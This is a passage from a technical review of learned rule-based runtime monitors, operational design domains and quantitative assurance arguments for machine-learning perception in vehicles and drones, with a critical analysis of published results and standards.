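A single tree may perform poorly because of chance features of its training data, so Torfah's group also trained several trees and took a majority vote. *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues, 2025) reports the group's proof that the error rate of such a vote falls exponentially with the number of monitors. But the vote will still be wrong if most of the trees miss the same danger.

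Nesterini, Torfah and colleagues compared the tree ensemble with rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measurements change over time. Their method tries many short formulas, adjusts the thresholds, and keeps the formula with the lowest score, which includes a heavy penalty for missing most unsafe drives or raising alarms on most safe ones. An ensemble of ten formulas then adds up how far the measurements lie from each formula's boundary, instead of counting votes equally.

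The team used two simulated tasks. In one, a car followed another car using a camera, and a dark box beside the road could mislead its vision system. In the other, a car had to detect traffic cones and change lanes before touching them. The monitors learned from 2,000 drives for each task and then classified 400 new ones, using only observations up to 100 simulation steps before the end of each drive. The averages were:

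| Task | Monitor | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | Temporal rules | 95% | 95% | 77% |
| Following a car | Tree ensemble | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| Avoiding cones | Temporal rules | 93% | 81% | 96% |
| Avoiding cones | Tree ensemble | 94% | 100% | 4% |

In the first task, the tree ensemble classified every drive as safe and so missed all 69 unsafe ones, while the temporal rules caught 53 on average. In the second task, the trees were slightly more accurate than the rules but caught only about one unsafe drive in 24. Accuracy is a poor measure here because most drives were safe.

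The averages for the cone task also make the temporal rules look better than they are. An accuracy of 93% means about 28 wrong verdicts in 400 drives, and a recall of 96% means that only about one of these was a missed failure. The other 27 or so were false alarms, compared with about 23 justified alarms, so fewer than half of all alarms were justified. The published precision of 81% is an average over ten training runs, a few of which probably produced very many false alarms.

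Nesterini and colleagues attribute the trees' poor results to the shortage of unsafe drives in the training data, which meant that a tree could make few errors by always predicting "safe". Balancing the training data greatly increased the number of failures that Prophecy caught and might also help these trees, so the comparison does not show that trees are unsuitable for the task. The temporal rules took 16 hours to learn for the first task, compared with about one hour for the trees.

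The formulas are much shorter than the trees, which had up to 200 nodes. One formula for the first task is, in the notation of the logic:

F[321, ∞) G (number of black pixels < 37.6)

In this formula, F means "at some point" and G means "from then on", so in a recording that has an end, the formula holds whenever the last image has fewer than 38 black pixels, whatever happened before. Nesterini and colleagues instead read it as a requirement that the number of black pixels stay below 38 after at least 321 steps. They find this plausible because a safe car should not get too close to a dark object. Their reading could lead readers to think the monitor checks the whole drive, when it only applies a threshold to the latest image.

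The temporal rules also gave only one verdict per drive in this test, at a moment chosen with knowledge of when the drive ended. A monitor in a car has to give verdicts continuously, and each one is another chance for a false alarm. The alarms did not operate the brakes, so the results do not show how many collisions the rules would have prevented.

### Rules about a crowd of robots

In *Safe and Efficient Social Navigation through Explainable Safety Regions*, Toscano-Duran, Gonzalez-Diaz and colleagues (2025) looked for rules about the pattern formed by a whole group of robots, whereas the rules in the driving simulations used measurements from one vehicle. The researchers simulated 20 small robots crossing a square in four opposing streams, in 10,000 runs of 200 seconds each. The robots followed a hand-designed navigation method modelled on pedestrians, so these rules predict whether the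 group moves safely, not the errors of a learned component.

The measurement is persistent entropy, which describes how evenly the robots are spread out. Imagine a disc around each robot and let all the discs grow at the same rate. As they touch, the robots join into larger and larger groups. Each merger ends a "bar", whose length records how far the discs had grown. If pᵢ is the length of bar i as a share of the total length, the entropy is

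H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is highest when the bars are equal in length. For five bars, the maximum is ln 5, or 1.61, while bars of lengths 1, 1, 2, 2 and 8 give 1.25. Low entropy means some robots are bunched together and others are far away.

Runs with low entropy tended to have collisions, and runs with high entropy tended to have deadlocks, in which robots block each other. The team first fitted a more complex model with a statistically chosen safety margin, then approximated its safe region with short rules. One version predicts no collisions if the mean or median entropy over the run is above 2.68. It covered 69% of the collision-free runs and wrongly included 9% of the runs with collisions. For deadlocks, the entropy had to be at most 2.75, with 91% coverage and 21% error. Only a narrow band from 2.68 to 2.75 meets both limits, and the paper gives no coverage or error for it.

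Five rules based on the robots' settings, such as the safety margin each robot keeps, covered slightly more of the collision-free runs (73%) but also covered 29% of the runs with collisions. Two of the five were redundant. With an ordinary rule learner, the advantage of entropy was much smaller. Twenty rules about entropy were right on 84.6% of runs, compared with 83.6% for eight rules about the settings.

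The entropy rules use the average entropy over a complete run, so they can classify a run only after it ends and cannot serve as a runtime monitor. The rules about settings are less accurate but can guide an engineer before the robots start moving. Toscano-Duran and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by finding settings that keep the entropy in the safe band, but they have not yet tried this.

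### A flight test with limits set by hand

Real flights add vibration, changing light and imperfect sensors. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes flights by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) with a detector that checks for people on a landing pad before an air taxi lands. A six-rotor drone represented the air taxi, and mannequins represented the people. The detector was a small YOLOv7 network trained on aerial images. The drone flew twelve times in October 2022 at an airport in Cochstedt, Germany, and one of those flights ended early because of a power problem.

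Engineers set the ODD limits by hand, using the available training data and their own judgement. The altitude had to be between 20 and 50 metres, the speed at most 10 metres per second, and the camera within 10 degrees of its normal downward angle. The drone also had to stay inside permitted areas.

A second check, derived from data, compared each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (a substitute for contrast) with those of the training images. It combined the four measurements using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between them. The team chose a cut-off beyond which there were too few training images to trust the detector. The check was based only on how closely images resembled the training images, so neither part of the monitor contained rules learned from the detector's successes and failures.

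The flights produced 6,993 images. The team picked 587 at random and labelled the 684 people in them:

| | All labelled images | Images within the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 74% | 96% |
| Recall | 51% | 87% |

Hand-set limits on altitude, speed and camera angle separated good conditions from bad ones far better than the weather and light attributes in the driving study. But this was fairly easy because six of the twelve flights deliberately broke the limits, some by a wide margin, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The results show that the detector does badly far outside the ODD, but they provide little evidence on whether 50 metres is the right altitude limit. Testing that would require many images from just above and just below 50 metres.

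The monitor would also have rejected images containing at least 280 of the 684 people, or about 40%. The detector found about 349 people in total, so at a recall of 87% within the ODD, the images there can have contained no more than about 400. Even within the ODD, the detector missed 13% of people, a high rate for a system meant to prevent an aircraft from landing on someone. Torens and colleagues point out that the aircraft could hover for a few seconds and examine many images, but this helps only to the extent that the detector does not keep missing the same person.

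On the last flight, three layers of transparent tape over the lens simulated a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measurement never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 on the comparison flights. A rule with a threshold between these values would have caught this fault, although the test included only one level of blur, which was severe.

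The detector and the monitor both ran on the drone's onboard computer, but the monitor was not connected to the autopilot. Its warnings appeared on a video feed for an operator on the ground, and the team calculated the improvement afterwards from the recorded images. The flights, made by one drone at one airfield in a single week, provide real-world evidence that operating conditions can predict a detector's performance. They did not test whether automatic alarms would have made the landings safer.

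## How rules enter an assurance argument

In the German flight tests, the detector missed 13% of people even inside its operational design domain (ODD). Whether that is tolerable depends on how often a missed person leads to an accident, which a count of labelled images doesn't measure. An assurance case therefore has to connect the miss rate to the risk of an accident.

### From the top claim down to a rule

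*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the gap with two sample claims from the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues. The first is that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles. The second is that an object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The templates do not show how the second figure affects the first, so a reader could not work out how many crashes a better detector would prevent.

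Engineers close the gap by working down from a claim about the whole system. For the delivery vehicle, this claim might limit how often it hits someone per million kilometres. A hazard analysis lists the ways this could happen, such as the brakes failing, a person stepping out too late for any vehicle to stop, or the detector missing someone. The team gives each cause a share of the permitted total, and the detector's share becomes a limit on how often it may miss someone without an alarm. For this step, Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failures behind it. They suggest setting the permitted total so that the new system is at least as safe as the human or conventional system it replaces.

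Kläs and colleagues argue that a failure probability makes sense for a learned component, even though software gives the same output whenever it gets the same input in the same state. They reason that the component almost certainly contains faults, but how often operation will trigger one is uncertain. They also want a parallel argument that the team has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Otherwise a lenient target would excuse a developer from removing faults that are easy to remove.

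A rule set enters near the bottom of this structure, both as evidence and as a safeguard. Using it as evidence requires an argument that the calibration data were fresh, representative and correctly labelled. Using it as a safeguard requires an argument that the light sensor works, the alarm comes early enough and the vehicle can still stop.

### The combined bound

The two roles meet in one formula. It needs four quantities:

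- f: the component's failure rate on cases inside its scope
- o: the probability that a case lies outside the scope
- d: the share of in-scope failures that trigger an alarm
- e: the share of out-of-scope cases that trigger an alarm

Suppose every alarm leads to a safe fallback. An in-scope case is then unsafe only if the component fails and the monitor stays silent, which has probability f(1 − o)(1 − d). Kläs and colleagues' worst-case assumption, that the component always fails outside the scope, makes the unsafe share there o(1 − e). Together:

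unsafe ≤ f(1 − o)(1 − d) + o(1 − e)

The formula does not assume that alarms and failures are independent, because d is the alarm rate among failures.

For the delivery vehicle, a team could treat all 1,000 test images as in scope. Then f is 11%, o is zero and d is 96/110, or 87%. The result is 1.4%, which corresponds to the 14 people missed without an alarm. Alternatively, the team could let the rule define the scope. Then f is 2%, o is 30%, and e is 100% because the monitor checks the same conditions that define the scope. No alarms occur inside the scope, so d is zero, and the result is again 1.4%.

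Combining the two would count the same rule twice. If the team used the 2% failure rate inside the rule and also credited the monitor with catching 87% of failures, it would get 0.18%, about an eighth of the true figure.

### The stop-sign example in full

With testing alone, Kläs and colleagues' stop-sign component needed fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 images to show with 99.99% confidence that its failure rate, f, was below 0.2%. Reserving 0.05% for out-of-scope use lowered that limit to 0.15%.

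Alarms raise the limit again. In the example, the test produces about 200 failures and the monitor catches 85 of them, or 42.5%. At 99.99% confidence, this supports a detection rate of only about 30%. For out-of-scope use, the researchers assume that half of the cases arise because the vehicle has left Germany, and that a GPS check catches 99% of those, so e is 0.495. The limit on f becomes

(0.002 − 0.0005 × 0.505) / (0.9995 × 0.7) = 0.0025

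Kläs and colleagues subtract fd in their own version instead of the exact term, fd(1 − o). Because o is so small, this changes the limit by only about 0.02% of its value.

Wrong labels also matter. If 0.1% of the images carry a wrong label, the worst case is that each one hides a miss, so the team has to add 0.1 percentage points to the measured failure rate. Kläs and colleagues give the two counts in the first row below, and the binomial formula gives the others:

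| The argument takes account of | Limit on f | Misses allowed in 100,000 | Misses allowed with 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.20% | 148 | 63 |
| Also out-of-scope use | 0.15% | about 105 | about 25 |
| Also alarms on failures | 0.21% | about 160 | about 75 |
| Also the GPS check | 0.25% | about 190 | about 105 |

Mislabelling one example in a thousand does more harm than the monitor does good. A developer who can afford only one of a better monitor and a second round of labelling might do well to choose the labelling.

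The team can measure the detection rate d only on failures, and a good component produces few. If the test had produced 20 failures and the monitor had caught them all, the lower bound on d at 99.99% confidence would still be only 63%. Skipping d and counting the failures that passed without an alarm is often simpler. In the example there are 115, which gives an upper bound of 0.16% on their rate. Multiplying the separate bounds for f and 1 − d gives 0.18% and relies on two bounds that could be wrong instead of one. The separate figures still help the team decide which part to improve.

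Kläs and colleagues give e no credit for general out-of-scope detectors, which flag inputs unlike the training data. To measure such a detector's absolute detection rate, a team would need a representative sample of everything outside the scope, including sign designs that do not exist yet. The team can measure false alarms on German signs and compare two detectors on a chosen collection of odd images, but neither gives that rate. Kläs and colleagues still recommend these detectors as a last line of defence. The team can quantify the GPS check because it knows where the border is and can estimate how often vehicles cross it. By the same reasoning, a brightness rule can receive credit for detecting darkness but not for detecting a hazard that nobody listed.

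### From missed frames to a crash

Salay and colleagues built ISCaP, a template that links missed frames to crashes. For each hazard, it multiplies three probabilities: that the dangerous situation arises, that perception errors then form a dangerous pattern, and that the pattern ends in a crash. To get the second, they estimate the probability of the pattern under each operating condition and weight it by how common the condition is.

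In their example, a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, with a laser-based detector running at ten frames per second. The tracking software stops tracking the stopped car after nine consecutive missed frames. Using simulation and simple physics, the team found that braking must then lapse for about five more frames to cause a crash. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames in an approach of up to 55 frames.

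The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. Adding margins for sampling error raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. If misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames is about 0.001% in ordinary scenes and 0.2% in crowded ones. Weighting these probabilities by how common each type of scene is gives 0.01% per approach. At one approach every 500 metres, there are 0.0022 approaches per frame, so the bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame, or one crash in about 126 hours of driving.

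Nearly 90% of this bound comes from crowded scenes, where the evidence consists of three misses in 67 frames. Salay and colleagues used the normal approximation for the margin, which gives a bound of about 11%. The exact 99% bound is about 14%, and using it makes the final result about eight times worse. They also chose crowding as a condition because they expected it to cause more misses, but the raw rates do not support this. Rules learned from a detector's actual mistakes could replace such guesses, and Salvi and colleagues tried this approach in the fuzzy study.

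They used the eight "reliable" data clouds as the conditions. Their calculation is

0.232 × 0.0022 × 1 = 0.00051 per frame

The estimate multiplies the miss rate by the rate of encounters with a stopped car and assumes that every miss ends in a crash. At ten frames per second, this gives an upper bound of about 18 crashes an hour. The true rate would surely be far lower, but this bound is too high to support a safety claim. The study set no acceptable limit and left the judgment to a human expert.

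The figure is so high largely because Salvi and colleagues adopt the same 14 misses (nine plus five) but multiply by the miss rate for a single frame instead of the probability of 14 misses. If a crash needs 14 consecutive misses and these are independent, the chance is 0.232¹⁴, or about 1 in a billion for any given run of 14 frames. If any 14 misses in a 55-frame approach are enough, which is the cautious assumption in the original template, the chance is about 40% per approach.

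The weak point in both versions is the assumption that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in every later frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 is of a kind the detector never recognises, the chance of 14 misses in a row is at least 1 in 1,000, not 1 in a billion. The fuzzy rules cannot help because they were learned from single images and contain no information about how misses follow one another. To measure that, a team would have to label whole approaches and count each as one case. About 3,000 approaches without a dangerous run of misses would support an upper limit of 0.1% on the chance of such a run per approach, at 95% confidence.

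The 23% is hard to reconcile with the study's benchmark, where only about 0.5% of images contained a hazardous miss. The study's formula divides by all the images in a cloud, which should give a figure close to 0.5%. Dividing only by images with a stopped car ahead could give 23% if those images made up a believable 2% to 3% of the total, but that is not the study's formula. The results table labels the 23% as the rate of misperceptions, which elsewhere in the study means any missed object, but that rate was above 40% in the benchmark. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, and no reading of its definitions resolves it.

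Salvi and colleagues also expected the share of hazardous misses in the benchmark to stay below 0.00051, but it was about ten times higher. The factor 0.0022 counts one frame per stopped car, while the benchmark counts every image with a miss, so the benchmark can neither refute nor confirm the bound.

### The York method

These calculations combine numbers, but a team also needs to know which checks to carry out and record. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a procedure for this at the University of York. It has six stages:

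1. Scoping: decide which of the system's safety requirements fall on the learned component.
2. Requirements: restate them in terms that engineers can test. "Identify pedestrians in their correct position" might become a limit on how far a box may exceed the smallest box that contains the whole person.
3. Data: collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. Learning: train the model and record the reasons for each design choice.
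5. Verification: test the model on data that its developers have not seen, or prove properties of it.
6. Deployment: install the model, test the whole system, and monitor it in use.

Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a reusable outline of claims and evidence that the team fills in for its own system. If a late stage fails, the team may have to return to an early one.

A rule set's calibration counts belong in the verification stage. Hawkins and colleagues describe a network for predicting stopping distances that behaves safely everywhere except at three test points. They advise collecting more data around those points to find the exact conditions for failure, a kind of search that rule learning does systematically.

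In the deployment stage, the team must keep a log of the errors it expects from the model. It must then support the claims that the system detects these errors when they occur and that its response is acceptable. In one of the guidance's examples, which is very close to the delivery vehicle, developers have built a pedestrian detector for daylight, so the car measures the light and hands control to the driver when it falls below a set level. AMLAS does not explain how to choose this level, and a learned rule with a calibrated failure rate is one way to do it. The guidance also does not define how much monitoring is "sufficient", but the team can use the combined bound to set a required detection rate.

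A monitor whose rules are learned from data is itself a learned component, so the six stages apply to it too. It needs its own requirement, such as catching 85% of misses, and its own verification data, even though people can read its rules.

### Arguing that the rules are interpretable

Developers often offer readability as a reason to trust a rule set, and in an assurance case that claim also needs support. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, break the claim "this model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context" into parts. The method must explain the right thing and do so faithfully. The explanation must reach the right audience at the right time and in the right setting, in a format that suits that audience.

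Ward and Habli work through the example of a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease. One network turns a retinal scan into a map of tissue types, and another turns the map into a diagnosis. Nobody can read either network, but clinicians can inspect the map, and they work in the same order themselves. Ward and Habli conclude that the system's overall logic is transparent to clinicians, but they offer no test of whether clinicians understand the map. For the same system, Hawkins and colleagues suggest showing clinicians the maps without the diagnoses to see whether they can interpret them.

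Applied to a rule set, the pattern separates explaining the monitor from explaining the detector, which people often confuse. A rule about brightness describes the monitor exactly, because the rule is the monitor, but it does not explain the detector, which may miss people at dusk for reasons that merely coincide with changes in brightness. Ward and Habli warn that even explanations that closely match a model can mislead when they do not capture causes.

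The right form of explanation also depends on who needs it and when. A reviewer needs the complete rule set before deployment, while a remote operator who takes over at dusk needs a few words, such as "too dark for the camera". An accident investigator needs the recorded measurements and the version of the rules in force at the time. "Neuron 139445 is at most −1.788" would be in the wrong form for all three, although it describes its monitor as faithfully as the brightness rule does.

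### Objections and how far the replies go

In the fuzzy study, both the ODD and its monitor came from the same set of training images. If those images include too few wet roads at night, both may wrongly accept such roads. Judging by the study's description, the failure rates in its safety case also came from the images that formed the clouds. Because the monitor is built from the same rules as the ODD, it has largely the same gaps, which weakens Salvi and colleagues' claim that it protects against mistakes in the ODD.

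Fresh calibration data partly address this objection. If a team measures d on new failures inside the ODD, the result includes any blind spots that the ODD and the monitor share, as long as the new data contain those conditions. Data from a different town or camera are more likely to contain them. Conditions missing from every dataset belong in o, where the argument uses worst-case assumptions, and a separate sensor or a location check can reduce their effect.

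Retraining the network invalidates the old failure counts. Salay and colleagues argue that only the miss rates under each condition then need recalculating, because the hazards, the frequency of each condition and the structure of the argument stay the same. The same holds for rules about operating conditions, although the old rules may no longer separate the conditions where the network performs well from those where it performs badly.

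The team can redo the count with little effort by running the new network on the old test images. But once developers have adjusted a network in response to its test results, the next result on the same images will tend to overstate its performance. Hawkins and colleagues keep verification data away from developers for this reason, and they require the deployment stage to be repeated for every update. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that outside suppliers can change a model without notice, which undermines a case written for a frozen version. A monitor could check the version number along with the brightness, but only if the supplier reports the version reliably.

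The fuzzy monitor can keep learning after its first training, which Salvi and colleagues count as an advantage. But if it does, the evidence in the assurance case no longer describes the monitor in use. In their procedure, the software saves the current state and calls for a human review when accuracy is acceptable. A team could avoid the problem by installing only the saved version and letting a copy learn in the laboratory. The vehicle could hardly learn on the road anyway, because nobody identifies the people it missed. The use of accuracy as the trigger is less convincing, because a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.5% accurate when only 0.5% of images contain a hazardous miss.

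Some engineers doubt that quantifying confidence across a whole argument is worth the effort. Confidence here means a reviewer's degree of belief in each claim, not the confidence level of a binomial bound. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated the work three methods would take for an argument with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence. They estimated 13 hours for their own method, Certus, which lets reviewers use verbal levels from "reject" to "certain". They estimated 14 hours for a method based on Bayesian networks and 26 for one based on Dempster-Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability.

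They calculated these times from assumptions rather than measuring them. The most influential assumption is that each decision about a piece of evidence takes five minutes, which accounts for 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. If each decision took half an hour, the total would be 68 hours, still much less than the 280 or so hours it would take to label 100,000 stop-sign images at ten seconds each. The effort is therefore a weak objection. A harder objection to answer is that a number based on personal judgements looks as reliable as one based on counts.

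### What standards and regulators require

ISO 34503, published in 2023, covers how to write an operational design domain (ODD) for road vehicles. Salvi and colleagues explain that the format they used requires a monitor that detects when the vehicle leaves the ODD. ISO 34503 does not require anyone to learn the ODD's limits from a detector's mistakes.

ISO/PAS 8800, on road vehicles and artificial intelligence, followed in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, a step short of a full international standard. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to build a convincing safety claim. It also states that monitoring vehicles in the field from outside can indirectly affect their safety. A rule set is only one possible kind of evidence for such a safety claim.

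UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, dates from 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. It requires a safety case without prescribing a method or a pass mark. The case must cover how the product recognises and handles departures from its operational design domain (ODD), and the developer must track indicators of whether the claims still hold in service. A rising alarm rate from a rule-based monitor would be a natural indicator, because measuring it requires no labelled data.

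Aviation guidance goes further on monitoring but is less settled. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its concept paper on AI in March 2024. EASA (2026) lists the steps since then: a proposal for detailed specifications in November 2025 and a proposed third version of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. The third version was open for comment for ten weeks and, according to EASA, extends the guidance to symbolic AI, which includes hand-written rules. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported plans for a second rulemaking proposal in 2026, but EASA's September 2026 list contains only the first, from November 2025.

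EASA wants evidence that a system performs its function safely within its declared operational domain, and it advises authorities to ask how an applicant will detect data drift and falling performance after deployment. Torens and Gupta (2025) summarise the certification guidance more strictly, saying that it requires supervision of the environmental conditions during operation and a check that those conditions match the training data. A rule set about light or altitude fits the supervision requirement well but does not replace the comparison with the training data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that engineers must define an operational design domain (ODD) for the learned component itself.

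The industry standard meant to supply the detailed process, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing it, aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting information and worked use cases due in June 2027. Until the standard is published, an applicant who wants to use learned rules as ODD evidence has to agree the method with the regulator case by case.

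## What transparency costs in accuracy and what readers gain

A regulator willing to accept rules as evidence may still ask why the applicant chose them if an unreadable monitor would catch more failures. A readable monitor may miss more failures, raise more false alarms, or both, but it does not make the detector worse, because the detector runs unchanged beside it.

Suppose the delivery vehicle's detector fails on 200 of 10,000 frames. Suppose also that a readable monitor catches 100 of these failures and an opaque one catches 140, and that each raises false alarms on 490 (5%) of the 9,800 frames the detector handled correctly.

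| | Readable monitor | Opaque monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 100 | 140 |
| Missed failures | 100 | 60 |
| False alarms | 490 | 490 |
| 95% upper bound on missed failures per frame | 1.2% | 0.74% |

The bounds assume that the frames are independent. The detector is right on 98% of frames in both columns, but the readable monitor misses 40 more failures.

Readable rules could make up for their lower accuracy by helping the team improve the detector. If the rules pointed to a cause of failure, and retraining then cut the detector's failures from 200 to 120, a readable monitor that still caught half would also miss 60. However, the team could use readable rules to diagnose the detector in the laboratory and still install the opaque monitor in the vehicle.

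### Whether there has to be a cost

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and income. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, which needs more than 130 factors. A list of three rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

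She also argues that reading a model can make the next one more accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones. Many datasets allow many different models with about the same accuracy, which Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Noise in the data makes flexible models do worse on new cases, so analysts turn to simpler types of model, and a larger share of those perform about equally well. If simple functions can also approximate complicated ones closely, a large set of good models will probably include some simple ones. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning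 Models* (2019) gives assumptions that guarantee this. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) proves that, for one kind of linear regression, adding noise to the measurements increases the share of good models.

The argument depends on noise, meaning that the same inputs can have different outcomes. Rudin accepts that image recognition is different, because a picture of a chair always contains a chair, and that complex neural networks dominate such tasks. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that some vision networks with built-in interpretable steps, such as comparison with known cases, were as accurate as unconstrained ones. But a person can inspect only parts of such a network, so it is not transparent in the way a rule list is.

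A monitor that uses operating conditions works on a table, even though the detector works on images. The table is noisy, because the detector may find the person in one frame and miss them in another with the same brightness and contrast. Rudin's argument therefore suggests that a short rule set should do about as well as any other model that uses the same measurements. This fits earlier results, in which a random forest barely beat a single tree at predicting missed pedestrians, and a neural network did no better than a tree on the fuzzy study's eight attributes.

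A monitor that uses the whole image or the network's internal activity has far more information than one limited to measurements that people understand. A fixed detector gives the same answer every time it processes the same image, so there is little of the noise that Rudin's argument depends on. Most of the accuracy lost to transparency therefore probably comes from limiting the measurements, not from the if-then form of the rules.

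### Many good rule sets, and what counts as an explanation

The Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the same data well, also makes it risky to draw strong conclusions from one rule set. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) describes this as ambiguity about which model to interpret. In the delivery vehicle's data, "brightness is at least 60" and "it is before 5 pm" might separate successes from failures equally well, but the two rules would give opposite verdicts during a dark thunderstorm at noon. The problem also affects opaque models, since *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) finds the effect even more pronounced in more flexible families of models.

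A team can benefit from the ambiguity. According to Rudin, computers can now list all the small decision trees that come close to the best accuracy on a given dataset. Engineers could check which conditions appear in every tree, then pick a tree whose conditions make physical sense. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues more generally that people can choose among such models by their own preferences without losing performance.

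João Marques-Silva, who works on automated reasoning, argues in *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) that most methods for explaining learned models offer no guarantee of rigour, which makes their use in safety-critical systems problematic at best. He extends the criticism to decision trees, because a path through a tree can contain any number of redundant conditions.

Suppose a decision tree first tests whether it is raining. In rain, it predicts "reliable" if the image's brightness is at least 60. In dry weather, it predicts "reliable" for those images and also for darker ones with a contrast of at least 20. The path for a bright image in rain has two conditions, rain and brightness, but brightness alone is enough for the prediction. An engineer who took the path as the explanation might add an unnecessary weather condition to the operational design domain (ODD).

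A rigorous explanation, in Marques-Silva's sense, is a set of conditions that guarantees the model's output whatever the other measurements are, and that loses this guarantee if any condition is removed. For a tree, a program can find one quickly by freeing each measurement in turn and checking whether any path to a different answer becomes possible. For ordered rule lists and random forests, finding one is hard in the worst case, although modern solvers often succeed.

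Rudin and Marques-Silva agree that informal explanations of opaque models are unreliable, but they disagree about whether a readable model needs a separate explanation. Marques-Silva's method needs little computation, so it is a practical check to run on a monitor's decision tree before anyone reviews it. Its guarantee covers only the monitor's verdict. For example, it can prove that brightness alone kept the alarm silent, but it can't prove that the detector found a person who was there.

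### Choosing a point on the curve

Instead of arguing about whether a trade-off exists, a team can measure it. Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, did this for a monitor that predicts when an aircraft can trust its camera while taxiing. The monitor uses the time of day, the clouds and the aircraft's starting position. The team searched for small decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches can rejoin, and scored each for accuracy and explainability. The explainability score rewards small diagrams and conditions that the user prefers. A diagram is Pareto-optimal if no other diagram is better on one score without being worse on the other. The paper shows three:

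| Accuracy | Explainability |
|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0.61 | 0.95 |

The middle diagram is four points less accurate but much easier to explain. Its whole rule is to trust the camera in the morning if the aircraft starts within 2.5 metres of the centre line, and at any time if it starts within 0.5 metres.

Accuracy here means agreement with the existing monitor, a decision tree trained on 200 simulations. The scores do not measure how often the camera system failed. If an engineer installed the original monitor and used the diagram only to understand it, the diagram would be a surrogate that was wrong about the monitor in one case out of ten. Installing the diagram as the monitor would remove that mismatch, but the team would then have to count the failures the diagram missed.

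The sample size may also be too small for the stated guarantee. Torfah and colleagues used 333 samples to find, with 95% confidence, a diagram within five points of the best possible accuracy. That number is enough only if some diagram of the permitted size matches the monitor perfectly. If 0.94 was the best any diagram achieved, as their discussion suggests, this condition fails and their more general formula requires about 14,000 samples.

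The same four-point difference in overall accuracy can also affect safety very differently depending on which frames the monitor gets wrong. The invented case has 10,000 frames and 200 failures, so four points is 400 frames. Those could all be extra false alarms, or they could include all 200 failures, missed by the monitor. Torfah and colleagues let the user give some samples more weight than others, and a safety team would need to use that option.

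The same problem affects methods that search for the best tree. Rudin describes a common objective, which is to minimise

share of cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. Under this objective, the readable monitor in the invented case would score worse than a tree that never raises an alarm. The monitor gives 590 wrong verdicts (100 missed failures and 490 false alarms), while that tree gives only 200. The monitor scores better only if the team counts a missed failure as at least about five times as bad as a false alarm.

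CART builds a decision tree one question at a time without looking ahead, whereas an optimal method searches for the best whole tree within a size limit. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) compares the two on 109 datasets. CART without a depth limit had the highest average accuracy on new data, slightly above that of optimal trees limited to five questions in a row, but its trees were five times larger. The main benefit of optimal trees is therefore better accuracy at the same size. In contrast, *MurTree* (2020) notes that random forests typically gain accuracy but lose interpretability.

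Smaller trees also make better evidence, because each leaf gets more calibration cases. A tree five questions deep has at most 32 leaves. If 30,000 calibration cases are spread evenly, each leaf gets about 940, and the upper bound on the failure rate of a leaf without failures is 0.7% at 99.9% confidence. With five times as many leaves, each gets about 190 cases and the bound rises to 3.6%. A smaller tree can therefore support a stronger claim even if it is slightly less accurate.

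### Boundaries that boxes fit badly

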